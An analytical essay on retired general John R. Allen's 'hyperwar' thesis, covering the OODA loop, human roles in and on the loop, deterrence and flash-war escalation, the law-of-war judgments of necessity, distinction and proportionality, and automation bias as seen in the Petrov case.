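# John R. Allen on human control and speed in AI-enabled warfare

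## Allen, hyperwar and the speed of machine decisions

John R. Allen, a retired four-star US Marine Corps general, argues that artificial intelligence will make war too fast for people to make most of the decisions, and that the United States risks losing to quicker opponents unless it adapts early. He also argues that any attack requires three judgments: whether to attack at all, who is a lawful target, and how much force is justified. He and the entrepreneur Amir Husain gave "hyperwar" its present meaning of war in which AI speeds up sensing, deciding and acting so much that people make few of the individual decisions.

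Allen served in the Marine Corps from 1976 to 2013. He was deputy commander of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and from July 2011 to February 2013 he commanded the NATO force and the American troops in Afghanistan. In 2014 President Obama made him envoy to the coalition against Islamic State. He became president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in November 2017, and most of his writing on AI dates from his time there. He resigned in June 2022 during a federal investigation into whether he had secretly lobbied for Qatar. Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 2023 without bringing charges.

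He also had a business interest in the subject. The Brookings report *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen, 2018) disclosed that Allen sat on the board of directors of SparkCognition, an AI company that Husain founded and ran, and that the company worked in fields the report discussed. When Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, joined its advisory board, SparkCognition spoke of refining "our concept of Hyperwar". The company's own press published the book of that name. In May 2020 SparkCognition (2020) announced a subsidiary for government and defence customers, again with Allen on the board. The case for buying military AI faster therefore came from two men whose company sold it. Their argument may still be right, but their claims about what the technology can do need support from elsewhere.

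### The loop and the person's place in it

Allen and Husain build on John Boyd's model of how a pilot, a crew or a whole army responds to events. Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided the response into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the "OODA loop"). For example, a ship's crew sees a radar contact (observe), uses the contact's speed and course and the current political situation to work out whether it is an airliner or a missile (orient), chooses to fire or hold (decide), does so (act), and looks again. The side that completes the loop faster acts on more recent information, while its opponent responds to a situation that has already changed.

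The American Security Project's short explainer *Hyperwar* gives an example of each of the three roles a person can have in such a cycle. *In the loop*, a person decides whether to go ahead before the system acts. In Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, software finds targets in drone footage and passes them to human decision-makers. *On the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in to stop it. The Phalanx, a ship's gun, has an autonomous mode in which it picks out threats by radar and fires. *Out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the individual action. The American Security Project puts Raytheon's LOCUST drone swarm here, mainly because operators would struggle to steer so many drones directly, but that does not necessarily mean they could not approve or stop an attack.

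Speed most weakens the control of the person *on* the loop, who supervises the machine and can interrupt it. Interrupting works only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong before the machine acts.

### The argument of "On Hyperwar"

"On Hyperwar" appeared in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. According to the defence news outlet C4ISRNET, Allen and Husain describe hyperwar in a series of vignettes in which swarms of unmanned weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, find their targets' weak points, and act without waiting for a person. They rank the change with the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg. The argument also appears in Husain's 2018 essay collection, *Hyperwar*.

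In an extract from that book, Husain and Allen begin with the limits of human decision-making, which they call potent but short on speed, attention and diligence. Every decision takes effort, they write, and after enough of them a person needs rest. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the finding that judges low on glucose decided appeals wrongly. Their argument doesn't depend on this finding, since few people doubt that a staff officer performs worse by a third night shift.

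Software does not tire, and it costs little to copy. Husain and Allen reason that on cheap hardware it could provide "an infinite supply of tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making". That supply makes close coordination possible. A force can win by being stronger at one place for as long as the fight there lasts, without being stronger overall. Suppose a defender has 300 vehicles, thirty at each of ten positions. An attacker who brings 100 to one position outnumbers the defence there by more than three to one. If the attackers can scatter before help comes and repeat this elsewhere, the defender never gets to use all 300 vehicles together. This takes many linked choices about routes, targets, timing and the enemy's reserves, which machines could make for a large group of sensors and weapons at once.

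Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, sketched how a program might plan a battle. Planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces. Husain's program would divide the battlefield into cells and make this comparison for each cell over a short span of time. It would then look for the plan that moves the fewest of its own units and does the most damage to the enemy, and it could improve by playing against itself millions of times. Husain points out that no human commander could follow thousands of such figures as they change.

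In the extract, people set goals through "broad, high-level inputs", while the machines plan, execute and adapt, making "thousands of individual decisions with no additional input". Husain was more careful when C4ISRNET interviewed him in 2017. He said that pulling the trigger might still require a person in the loop for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and that the choice to start a war rests with people. He warned that reducing human control too far too soon would endanger safety and transparency, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to an enemy with a faster decision loop. Husain was speaking only for himself, and he did not say where the balance lies.

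Another reason Husain and Allen give for moving decisions onto the weapon is that a remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which adds delay and which an enemy can jam. A drone that decides for itself keeps working when the link fails. This seems a stronger argument than the one about fatigue, because the machine doesn't have to decide better than a person, only better than a drone that has lost contact with its pilot.

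The speed argument also requires machines to decide well, because copying software multiplies decisions without improving them. If the program misreads a situation, every copy may misread it in the same way at the same moment. Husain's later evidence that machines decide well includes AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in simulation. But a simulated dogfight, with one opponent and a clear score, is much simpler than choosing where to concentrate an army's drones while the enemy feeds false data to their sensors.

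### Three definitions

Allen and Husain defined hyperwar in more than one way. In 2017 they described it as conflict in which decisions by people are "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The American Security Project quotes that wording from the article, and the book extract repeats it almost unchanged.

By August 2018 they had loosened it. In a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, on AI and the balance of power, they wrote that hyperwar "is not defined by autonomous weapons alone". Its speed comes in almost equal parts from AI that analyses intelligence in near real time and from AI decision support, which proposes options but leaves the decision to a commander. They wrote that the whole chain from detection to action accelerates even where people control the weapons or the weapons are only partly autonomous.

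The loosest definition dates from December 2021, when the two men spoke to a Pentagon analysis programme. In Allen and Husain's *AI Will Change War* (2021), the organisers' summary of that session, Allen defines hyperwar as "the acceleration of conflict through the emergence of advanced and advancing technologies". This definition doesn't mention AI or people, though the summary may have trimmed what he said, and the same page includes a prediction of an OODA loop that takes almost no time. In his article a month earlier, Husain had kept closer to the original sense, describing conflict so automated that it ends up "minimizing human control over most decisions".

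The choice of wording determines whether "hyperwar" includes an air campaign in which software proposes every target and an officer considers and approves every strike. Under the 2017 wording, the campaign is not hyperwar, however fast it goes, because a person still makes the most important decisions. Under the August 2018 wording, it clearly is. The 2021 wording also includes it, but would include the wars that radar and the jet engine sped up as well.

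The 2017 definition gives humans almost no place in hyperwar, but the other two definitions leave their role open. Under those, a force could gain its speed from quicker intelligence and staff work and still have a person decide whether to fire. Evidence for one version of hyperwar is therefore weak evidence for another. If AI cuts the time needed to search drone footage from hours to minutes, that supports what Allen and Husain wrote in August 2018, but it doesn't show that people must give up the decision to fire. The danger is that a reader accepts the loose claim, which is hard to dispute, and then bases policy on the strict one.

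### Johnson's objection

James Johnson, who works on international relations at the University of Aberdeen, draws a different conclusion from the same loop. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that the spread of AI makes human judgment in command more important. He says the popular picture of the OODA loop focuses on speed and leaves out most of what Boyd meant by "orient". For Boyd, orientation was a person's whole view of the world, shaped by heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding events. Because orientation governs what people notice and then how they decide and act, a machine that goes through the loop quickly with a poor orientation will just make wrong decisions sooner.

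Johnson thinks machines will orient poorly in war. Learning systems extract patterns from past data, but data about war are often sparse (for nuclear war there are almost none) or corrupted by deception, and the enemy reacts and changes the rules. He does not think armies can solve this problem by confining AI to small tactical decisions, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. He quotes Boyd to argue against seeking speed at every level, since the fast rhythm of small units has to work within the slower rhythm of higher command, or the whole force loses its cohesion. Armies also have an older way to act quickly, which is to tell junior commanders the aim and trust them to choose the method.

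He also doubts that a person in the loop is much of a safeguard. Under stress and time pressure, people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The software has also already selected what the officer sees. Johnson asks how much more human agency such a decision involves than one a machine makes alone. His question challenges a reassuring reading of the August 2018 definition, that decision support speeds up war without changing the human role.

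Allen's best reply would be to grant most of this and limit what he claims for speed. Johnson shows that human judgment is valuable, but in some fights people cannot exercise it in time. When a dozen missiles are seconds from a ship, either a machine decides or no one does, and navies accepted that when they gave the Phalanx an autonomous mode. People can apply their orientation earlier, when they decide what the system may shoot at, where and for how long. Broad human inputs followed by machine execution would then be a division of labour consistent even with Boyd's slower rhythm of higher command.

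The reply works for short, bounded, mostly defensive engagements, though Johnson could still answer that a wrong shot in one of them may have consequences far beyond it. The reply does not apply to a whole war. To use it, Allen would have to give up the "infinite supply" of *strategic* decisions that he and Husain promised in the book, because Johnson's case is strongest for strategy, where a few hours' delay usually does the least harm.

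Johnson held that machines, unlike people, cannot reason their way to the best explanation of something new, which is no longer a safe claim about AI. His worry about automation bias has held up better, because the more often the software is right, the less reason a hurried officer has to question it. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) add that commanders acquire their intuition through practice, so deferring to software erodes the skill they need to check it. They also warn that when everyone relies on the same models, nobody is left who thinks differently enough to notice what those models miss, whereas Husain and Allen had counted the ease of copying software as purely a benefit.

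Lacey (2026) argues the speed thesis more bluntly in *Humanity's Last Order*. He predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any nation that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people and expects by 2035 at the latest. Citing current wars, he says that Maven increased targeting speed fivefold and that adding Anthropic's model Claude increased it a further tenfold, making it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In Gaza, he writes, Israel's Lavender system reportedly found targets so quickly that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each.

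Those commanders were still in the loop, though barely. The figures show AI speeding up a war in the sense of August 2018, but they do not show a force losing because it kept people in the decision. Lacey relies on his forecast about general intelligence for that step. He does agree with Johnson that officers will need a deeper understanding of war than they have now. Lacey thinks they need it because they must put everything into the order they give before the machines take over, while Johnson wants them to keep using it once the fighting has begun.

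## What faster war would do to deterrence and escalation

In November 2017, four months after "On Hyperwar", Allen and three co-authors applied the idea to a sea battle between NATO and Russia. His co-authors were Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe, George Zambellas, a former head of Britain's Royal Navy, and Julian Lindley-French, a British defence analyst. GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, published their paper, "Future War NATO?". In the Battle of the North Cape, in December 1943, British warships sank the German battleship *Scharnhorst* off northern Norway. "Future War NATO?" describes a fictional second battle there in 2025, with two possible outcomes.

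Lindley-French summarised the paper's two scenarios when it came out. In one, Russian forces defeat a NATO naval task force because the allies had not invested in AI, quantum computing, and drone swarms for attack and defence. In the other, the task force fends off the attack because the allies decided in time to prepare for it.

### Deterrence by being ready to fight

Both stories rest on the theory that NATO prevents an attack by convincing Russia that the attack would fail. Allen was leading a larger GLOBSEC project on NATO's future at the time. Its final report, *One Alliance* (Lindley-French, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2017), sets out this theory, stating that NATO must be able to fight a future war if it is to deter one. Lindley-French was the lead writer, but Allen sat on the steering committee and commended the report to NATO's secretary general.

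They expected AI and quantum computing to shorten the time between decision and action from days and hours to minutes and seconds. They thought Russia's more unified forces could probably already complete the OODA loop faster than NATO's. An attacker that fast only has to beat the forces NATO can use before the fighting ends. The project therefore proposed a "Hyper War Centre of Excellence" and an agency modelled on DARPA. It also welcomed new rules that would let NATO's battalions in the east react to aggression without waiting for a new political decision in Brussels.

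The argument has a gap, because Russia still attacks in the version of the battle that NATO wins. The investment makes the defence succeed but doesn't deter the attack. Russia's leaders would have been deterred only if they had known beforehand that they would lose, and AI makes that harder to know. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made this point in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A government can count its rival's ships and aircraft, but it can't easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better without a fight. NATO could make the whole investment and still face an opponent who expects to win. Public demonstrations would help, but they would also show the enemy what to prepare for.

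The week the paper appeared, Lindley-French gave Canadian parliamentarians a further reason for investing, in evidence recorded by openparliament.ca. He described hybrid war, cyberwar and hyperwar as parts of one new escalation ladder, and warned that if NATO's conventional forces grew relatively weaker, "the nuclear threshold could well drop". A side that is losing quickly with conventional weapons has fewer options left before turning to nuclear ones.

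Allen returned to this problem in *Future War and the Defence of Europe* (2021), which he wrote with Lindley-French and Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe. The book opens with another scenario of defeat. According to Wavell Room's review, China and Russia act together in a campaign that includes cyberattacks on the British carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and a hypersonic missile fired at the US Navy in the Pacific. American reinforcements wait at sea because Europe lacks the means and practice to unload them, and a Russian ground invasion succeeds. Much of the defeat therefore results from a failure of port logistics, which faster software would not have fixed.

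In the book's hyperwar chapter, the three authors advise against matching Russia's growing stock of short- and intermediate-range nuclear systems. They want a concept of deterrence that covers conventional, digital and nuclear forces together and closes the widening gap between Europe's conventional and nuclear deterrents. Otherwise, they warn, Europe is open to "digital decapitation", presumably an attack on networks that cuts leaders off from their forces. The logic is that an opponent may gamble on a fast digital or conventional attack if it believes that NATO's only strong reply is nuclear and that NATO would not dare to use it. Stronger conventional and digital forces make that gamble less attractive. In *Future War and Defence of Europe*, a shorter piece on the book's themes, Allen, Hodges and Lindley-French (2021) combined this approach to deterrence with constant dialogue with adversaries,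 and called the combination a "dual-track strategy".

### The real 2025

No second Battle of the North Cape took place, but NATO did strengthen its position in the north. Vazquez (2025), in *Enhancing NATO's Naval Power in the High North*, points to the revived US 2nd Fleet and a new joint command in Norfolk, Virginia. The force NATO put to sea was still largely traditional. In September 2025, AFP's *Faced with Russian threat, NATO flexes military muscle in North Sea* (2025) described an exercise built around the carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*, with 20 ships and crewed jets overhead. The newer systems were mostly still being tested. That June, NATO ran a digital wargame to compare them with frigates, patrol aircraft and submarines (NATO, 2025), and Lester (2025), in *STEADFAST DUEL 2025*, reported "AI-driven experimentation" in the alliance's largest command exercise in recent history.

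The project's own figures implied roughly this. Lindley-French and colleagues wrote that NATO takes an average of 16 years to bring a capability from conception to use in the field. At that pace, a system conceived in November 2017 would arrive in 2033, eight years after the battle it was meant for.

The four authors were right that cheap unmanned craft would threaten expensive warships, though Russia was the side that suffered. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, Ukraine largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars, against warships worth hundreds of millions. The Odessa Journal reported that in a 2025 exercise a Ukrainian team with Magura V7 drone boats "sank" at least one NATO frigate. In one run, the defenders were still asking five minutes later whether the attack had begun. The rules favoured the attackers, since a hit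 counted once they had locked on to the ship at close range, but the defenders' slow reaction is still what the four authors had feared. Euromaidan Press' *We are f—* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some ten Ukrainian drone specialists quickly found and destroyed attacking NATO formations in a simulated land battle during Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia.

Scharre said in the same interview, however, that pilots remotely controlled most of the drones in Ukraine and that the drones were not really cooperating with one another. So events in 2025 confirmed the warning that NATO was slow and its ships were vulnerable, but they did not show that AI swarms or quantum computers decide battles.

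### Six implications

Allen and Husain's August 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, "AI Will Change the Balance of Power", lists six implications of autonomous forces. One is that insurgents will be able to disrupt states that lack good defences. Their example is an attack by 13 drones on Russia's Hmeymim airbase in Syria, which the Russians defeated with guns and electronic warfare; a larger attack under AI control might have gone differently. Another is that major rivals can modernise old equipment cheaply, as China has done by converting fighter jets of the 1950s and 1960s into drones. A third is that privacy will collapse in many countries as governments automate surveillance. The other three bear directly on deterrence and escalation.

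Allen and Husain argue that, nuclear weapons aside, the side that could field a larger army for longer has usually won. If machines replace soldiers, a small, rich state can buy the military strength its population could not supply. They point to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which already had outsized influence through money and technology, and imagine such states sending out fleets with very small crews, built in robotic factories. Military strength would then depend on capital, imported talent and intellectual property.

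The argument depends more on autonomy than on drones. Scharre notes that 10,000 drones at the front currently need about 10,000 people to fly them, so a small population still limits how many a country can use. That limit would mostly disappear once one person can launch a hundred. Software may also be easier to obtain than Allen and Husain assumed. The Belfer Center finds that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, have made military AI easier to adopt for states with smaller economies, although building such a model remains too expensive for most of them. A small state that relies on someone else's model may find that the supplier can influence how it fights.

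Allen and Husain think North Korea learned from the fall of Saddam Hussein that nuclear weapons keep the West from intervening, and they expect more states to follow its example. A regional power with such weapons could then use autonomous conventional forces against its neighbours, confident that its nuclear weapons would limit any retaliation. Allen and Husain call a country's own arsenal its "nuclear umbrella", a term most writers use for an ally's protection.

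Since the Cold War, strategists have called a version of this the stability-instability paradox, in which each side may feel safer starting a small war because both fear a nuclear one. *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* cites Kenneth Waltz's worry that nuclear weapons might bring a "spate of smaller wars", and Robert Jervis's warning that nobody can be sure such wars will stay below the nuclear threshold. Allen and Husain's version is more dangerous if Jervis is right, because faster forces leave less time to notice that a small war is approaching that threshold. It is also hard to reconcile with "Future War NATO?", where AI-enabled conventional strength was supposed to keep the peace by discouraging Russia from attacking NATO. The same kind of strength could encourage a regional power to attack a weaker neighbour.

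Allen and Husain expect fewer civilian deaths because weapons will be precise and commanders will be more willing to lose machines than soldiers. They concede that this may also make conventional wars "easier to sell in political terms". A president who sends drones instead of troops does not have to explain soldiers' deaths to the public.

Both effects can be real, and their relative size determines whether total civilian deaths rise or fall. Suppose 1,000 strikes kill two civilians each, or 2,000 in all. If better weapons halve the deaths per strike but leaders order 3,000 strikes because no pilots are at risk, 3,000 civilians die. Allen and Husain write that it "remains to be seen" whether greater freedom to act will lead to more conflict and "escalatory reprisals". They add only that the United States must prepare for it.

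Scharre makes the best case for the hopeful view. Air forces in the Second World War devastated cities to hit single factories, but guided bombs now let an air force that wants to spare civilians do so far more often. But he recalls that Richard Gatling hoped his rapid-firing gun would save lives by shrinking armies, and its successors killed great numbers of soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. Scharre also doubts that future wars will be bloodless, since he thinks governments seldom give up until people have suffered.

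Evidence on whether machines make leaders readier to fight is limited. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to attack, and that between equal powers this would encourage low-intensity conflicts that could grow. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from 2023, tested part of the idea. It modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country and found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, cutting its economic cost or raising the political reward, though none of these effects was certain. In a hypothetical scenario put to the Russian public, robotic technology made no significant difference to support for intervention, and moral arguments mattered most. This is evidence against the claim that robots make it easier to win public support for war, at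 least in one country and one scenario, but it is less relevant to leaders who don't need to persuade anyone.

The dissertation also recommends that the United States improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, rather than make the fighting itself cheaper, because the first two make its promise to defend others more credible. Allen and Husain tend not to distinguish between these aims, as though an inexpensive force were automatically a better deterrent.

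### Flash war

A month after the August 2018 article, Scharre compared automated war with automated trading in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), raising a danger that the article barely touches. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), later research concluded that high-speed trading algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. The mechanism was a feedback loop, in which one program's output becomes another's input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies speed as the distinctive feature of such crashes, since competition forces firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them.

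In a military version, one country's patrol drones might switch on their targeting radar whenever a foreign drone comes close. The other country's drones jam any radar that locks on to them. The first country's software treats jamming as the start of an attack, and fires. Each rule looks reasonable to the officers who approved it, but neither side could test its rules against the other's, and the whole sequence is over before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but these work because all the traders are subject to the same authority. Two countries at war have no such shared authority.

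Husain gave an assurance in 2017 that people would still choose whether to start a war. But in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre writes that people might make that choice and still lose the ability to control escalation or to stop when they want to.

The analogy has limits, and Scharre notes several himself. Missiles and aircraft take time to arrive, so he expects even a large exchange of missiles to last hours and a ground invasion days or weeks. Only a conflict in cyberspace could run its course in minutes. He also knows of no war that began purely by accident. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND (2025) likewise think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. If the 2010 crash is a guide, fast machines are more likely to worsen an existing crisis than to create one.

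A flash war would therefore probably be only the violent opening of a war. Leaders would learn that ships had been sunk and crews killed, and they would have some hours to decide what to do, with no reliable way to tell whether the other side had meant it. They would at least still control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they would face it sooner and angrier. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

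A wargame suggests that the speed of autonomous systems can both deter and destabilise. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe how players changed the settings of their autonomous systems to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The systems' speed then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An enemy may take a threat less seriously when the side making it risks no lives of its own, which is another possible consequence of what Allen and Husain call "antiseptic" war. One exploratory game can show that these effects are possible, but not how often they would occur.

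The effect of speed on escalation largely depends on whether it favours the side that shoots first. If a fleet's defences react within seconds and save it from an attack, its commander has time to find out what happened. But if the fleet would be lost unless it struck first, the commander has a strong reason not to wait. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* adds that aggressors have often started wars because a new technology seemed to offer a quick victory, and that AI may be especially tempting for this reason.

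*One Alliance* partly addresses the risk of a flash war by calling for redundancy, meaning spare systems and forces, so that no single blow can knock NATO out. A force that can absorb a first strike does not have to answer it at machine speed, which removes much of the pressure behind such a war. But the same project also proposed battalions that could react without waiting for Brussels, which would eliminate one of NATO's few pauses. The dialogue with Russia that Allen and his co-authors recommend and the treaties he later supported could settle rules before a crisis, but neither would stop an exchange already under way. Scharre has no remedy for that either. He told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on war is appealing but that he doesn't know how anyone would impose one.

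## Where Allen puts the human when a weapon can decide to kill

People can still choose which decisions to keep for themselves, even if nobody can limit the speed of war. Allen discussed that choice in his April 2018 Brookings report with the political scientist Darrell West, at a Brookings forum that June, and in a public conversation at Princeton University in October 2019. He sounded more worried about machines each time, though he was also speaking to different audiences.

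### Routine decisions and key ones

In the report, West and Allen expect commanders to delegate "certain routine, and in special circumstances, key decisions" to AI. They reason that the side that decides and acts fastest will generally win. They write that where the West positions "humans in the loop" will "ultimately dictate the West's capacity to be competitive".

They don't define a key decision or a special circumstance. The terms could cover both a captain who switches on a ship's automatic defences as missiles approach and a general who lets software choose which bridges in a city to bomb because the staff can't keep up. The only reason they give for delegating is to save time. But in the war they predict, time would nearly always be short, so delegation could easily become routine rather than exceptional.

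One of the report's nine recommendations is to maintain human oversight and control of AI. The passage that explains it deals only with civilian AI and gives no guidance on which decisions a commander should keep. West and Allen cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who wants AI systems to obey the laws that bind people, disclose that they are not human, and keep confidences. They also cite researchers who asked 1.3 million people to judge dilemmas such as whether a driverless car should kill its passengers or pedestrians, and then used the answers to automate such choices. That is an odd example of human control, since the car would apply an average of past opinions and nobody would decide at the time.

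*Turning Point*, West and Allen's 2020 book on AI policy, has more on the commander. West told the interviewer Andy Fitch that he and Allen wanted policies to keep humans in charge of AI, and that Allen liked to stress the need for "leaders of character" in faster wars. Fitch quotes a passage from the book calling for such leaders to be "educated in intuitive as opposed to deliberative decision-making". This is a real alternative to delegation, because it speeds up the person instead of replacing them. Experienced officers recognise some situations at a glance, but training might cut a decision from a minute to a few seconds, which is still too slow for some of the fights Allen has in mind.

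West also told Fitch that stated US policy still required a human to press the button before a drone fired. That fairly described the remotely piloted drones of the time, but it was too reassuring as a general account of US policy, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which Allen admired, allows weapons that choose their own targets.

### Where the weapon begins

On 12 June 2018 Allen moderated a panel on AI and security, transcribed in Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018). He raised the possibility of autonomous weapons fighting a hyperwar with, in theory, no human in the loop. He asked where in the process the human should be "to ensure that we remain true to our values", and called this "the pivot point" of much of the discussion. He was now tying the human's position to whether the United States kept to its values, whereas in April he had tied it to whether the West could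 compete. Allen did not say what should happen if the two aims call for different positions, and he said he didn't want to pursue the subject that day.

When someone in the audience spoke of "weaponized AI", Allen asked whether it begins when a Predator drone recognises a person's face and fires without any human involvement, or "well upstream", with a surveillance system that picks out people for others to attack later. The second possibility leads to Johnson's worry about software that has already selected what the officer sees, which a rule about who pulls the trigger would not address. Eight years later, in *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) still found a regulatory gap in the use of AI to develop targets. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to apply one standard of human control to the whole process, from developing a target to attacking it.

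Allen then described commanders' obligations under the law of armed conflict. They may use force only when it is necessary, they must be able to tell combatants from non-combatants, and they may use only enough force to accomplish the mission. When algorithms make decisions to keep up the speed of a conflict, he said, "you're no less responsible", though he expected accountability to become harder to determine. Susan Hennessey, a former lawyer at the National Security Agency, had explained why earlier in the discussion. The law works by holding someone accountable for a decision, but when no person made the decision, the blame could fall on the system's designer, whoever assembled the training data, or whoever deployed the system.

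Allen's reply holds the commander responsible without giving him control. A commander could be held responsible for a shot he neither foresaw nor had time to stop, just as a ship's captain can be held responsible for a collision while he was asleep. The prospect of blame may make the commander more careful about switching the weapon on, but it can't help him control the weapon once it is choosing targets.

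### Three judgments

Allen applied the same legal requirements to autonomous systems at Princeton on 2 October 2019. Princeton Engineering's *Avoiding dangers of AI in warfare requires responsible U.S. leadership* gives his definitions. *Necessity* is whether an attack is appropriate in the first place. *Distinction* is telling real targets from bystanders, and calling off the attack if the difference isn't clear. *Proportionality* is how much force to apply, and whether to attack again. Allen said "we are nowhere near" the point where an autonomous system can make all three judgments.

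Allen's version of proportionality is looser than the legal rule, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. One bomb may be the least force that can destroy a radar, but dropping it may still break the legal rule if it would kill forty patients in the clinic next door. The legal rule is also harder for a machine to apply, because the machine would have to weigh those lives against an advantage that depends on the commander's wider plan.

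AI has improved enormously since 2019, so "nowhere near" should be reassessed. Distinction depends partly on recognising objects, and machines are now far better at telling a tank from a bus. It is harder to judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier trying to surrender. Necessity depends on what the war is for and what else the commander could do. Allen asked for all three judgments, so a machine that excelled only at recognising targets would still fail his test.

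However, Allen limited his objection to what machines can do "right now". If a machine someday made all three judgments as well as a good officer, the objection would disappear. He also said the issue was less about the technology than about "the role of the human in this process". That suggests a reason for keeping people involved even if the machines were excellent, but he doesn't give one in Princeton Engineering's account.

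### Twenty missiles in 80 seconds

Allen told the Princeton audience that the issue was the level of human control. A person in the loop makes the go or no-go decision, and a person on the loop monitors the system. To see why the difference matters, consider an example that is not Allen's, in which 20 missiles arrive at a warship over 80 seconds, or one every four seconds.

An operator in the loop who needs ten seconds for each approval has time to approve only eight shots. The other 12 missiles get through unless something else stops them. An operator on the loop, who can only veto, lets the system fire at all 20 but has an average of four seconds to consider each one. If a proper check takes ten seconds, this operator can still check only eight properly and has little real control over the other 12 shots.

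Requiring approval therefore means fewer interceptions, while relying on a veto means less human judgment. The two rules also lead to opposite mistakes when time runs out. If one of the 20 radar tracks is really an airliner and the operator never gets to it, the ship leaves it alone under the approval rule but shoots it down under the veto rule.

The captain could also decide in advance that, for the next hour, the system may fire at anything in a certain sector that is flying low, above a set speed and straight at the ship. This takes no time during the attack, and well-chosen limits would exclude airliners. But the captain gives up the chance to notice something they didn't anticipate when setting the limits.

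It isn't obvious whether that captain is in the loop. DiNapoli thinks such labels depend on which process the loop covers, and gives a car's adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and steering, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. The captain decides about the salvo but not about individual missiles. DiNapoli reports that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Allen's two definitions don't settle whether the captain is in the loop, because they don't specify which decision the person has to make. DiNapoli would replace the idea of the loop with "meaningful human control", which people can exercise at several stages, including while a system is being developed.

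Missile defence is the easier case because all three of Allen's judgments are simpler. The ship is already under attack, so it almost certainly needs to fire. A missile has no one on board and can't surrender, and few civilian objects fly like one. Far from land, an interceptor is unlikely to hurt bystanders. Hesitating may also get the crew killed. Missile defence can still go wrong, even with people in the loop. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board.

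When the targets are people, the judgments are harder, but there is often more time to make them. A man in a house may be a fighter or his brother. He may be wounded, or his children may be in the next room, and these facts can change between the decision and the strike. An attacker who waits another ten minutes often loses only an opportunity, although soldiers under fire can't wait that long. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for missile defence and weakest for a planned attack on a person, where mistakes about who is a legitimate target are most likely.

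### Petrov and the habit of agreeing

A question from a student at Princeton led Allen to discuss automation bias. He said military leaders must learn not to be complacent about what automated systems recommend, and gave the example of Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the system reported that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged the alert to be false. Allen credited Petrov's training, instincts and understanding of the system, and said that without them "we might not be sitting here today".

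In Princeton Engineering's account, Petrov "declined to initiate a nuclear strike", which overstates his authority. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they would have decided what to do. This makes him a better example for Allen's purpose, since most people who work with military AI will also pass on or approve a machine's conclusions. Petrov later explained that the system had reported only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would have been much larger.

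He is a poor guide to what people usually do, though. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Taken at face value, human checking would catch only 20 to 40 of every 100 such errors. That is much better than none, but a general who counts on a person in the loop to stop a bad strike would be wrong more often than right. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite a 2024 review which found that people and AI together can do better than people alone, but add that the benefit fades once people stop checking.

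Petrov also had minutes to think, unlike the operator with four seconds per missile. His case supports keeping people in decisions slow enough for doubt to be useful. It also complicates *Turning Point*'s call for intuitive leaders. Petrov's instincts helped him because he knew the system well and could find a reason to distrust it. An officer who knows the system less well and has been trained above all to decide quickly may agree with the machine because that is the fastest choice.

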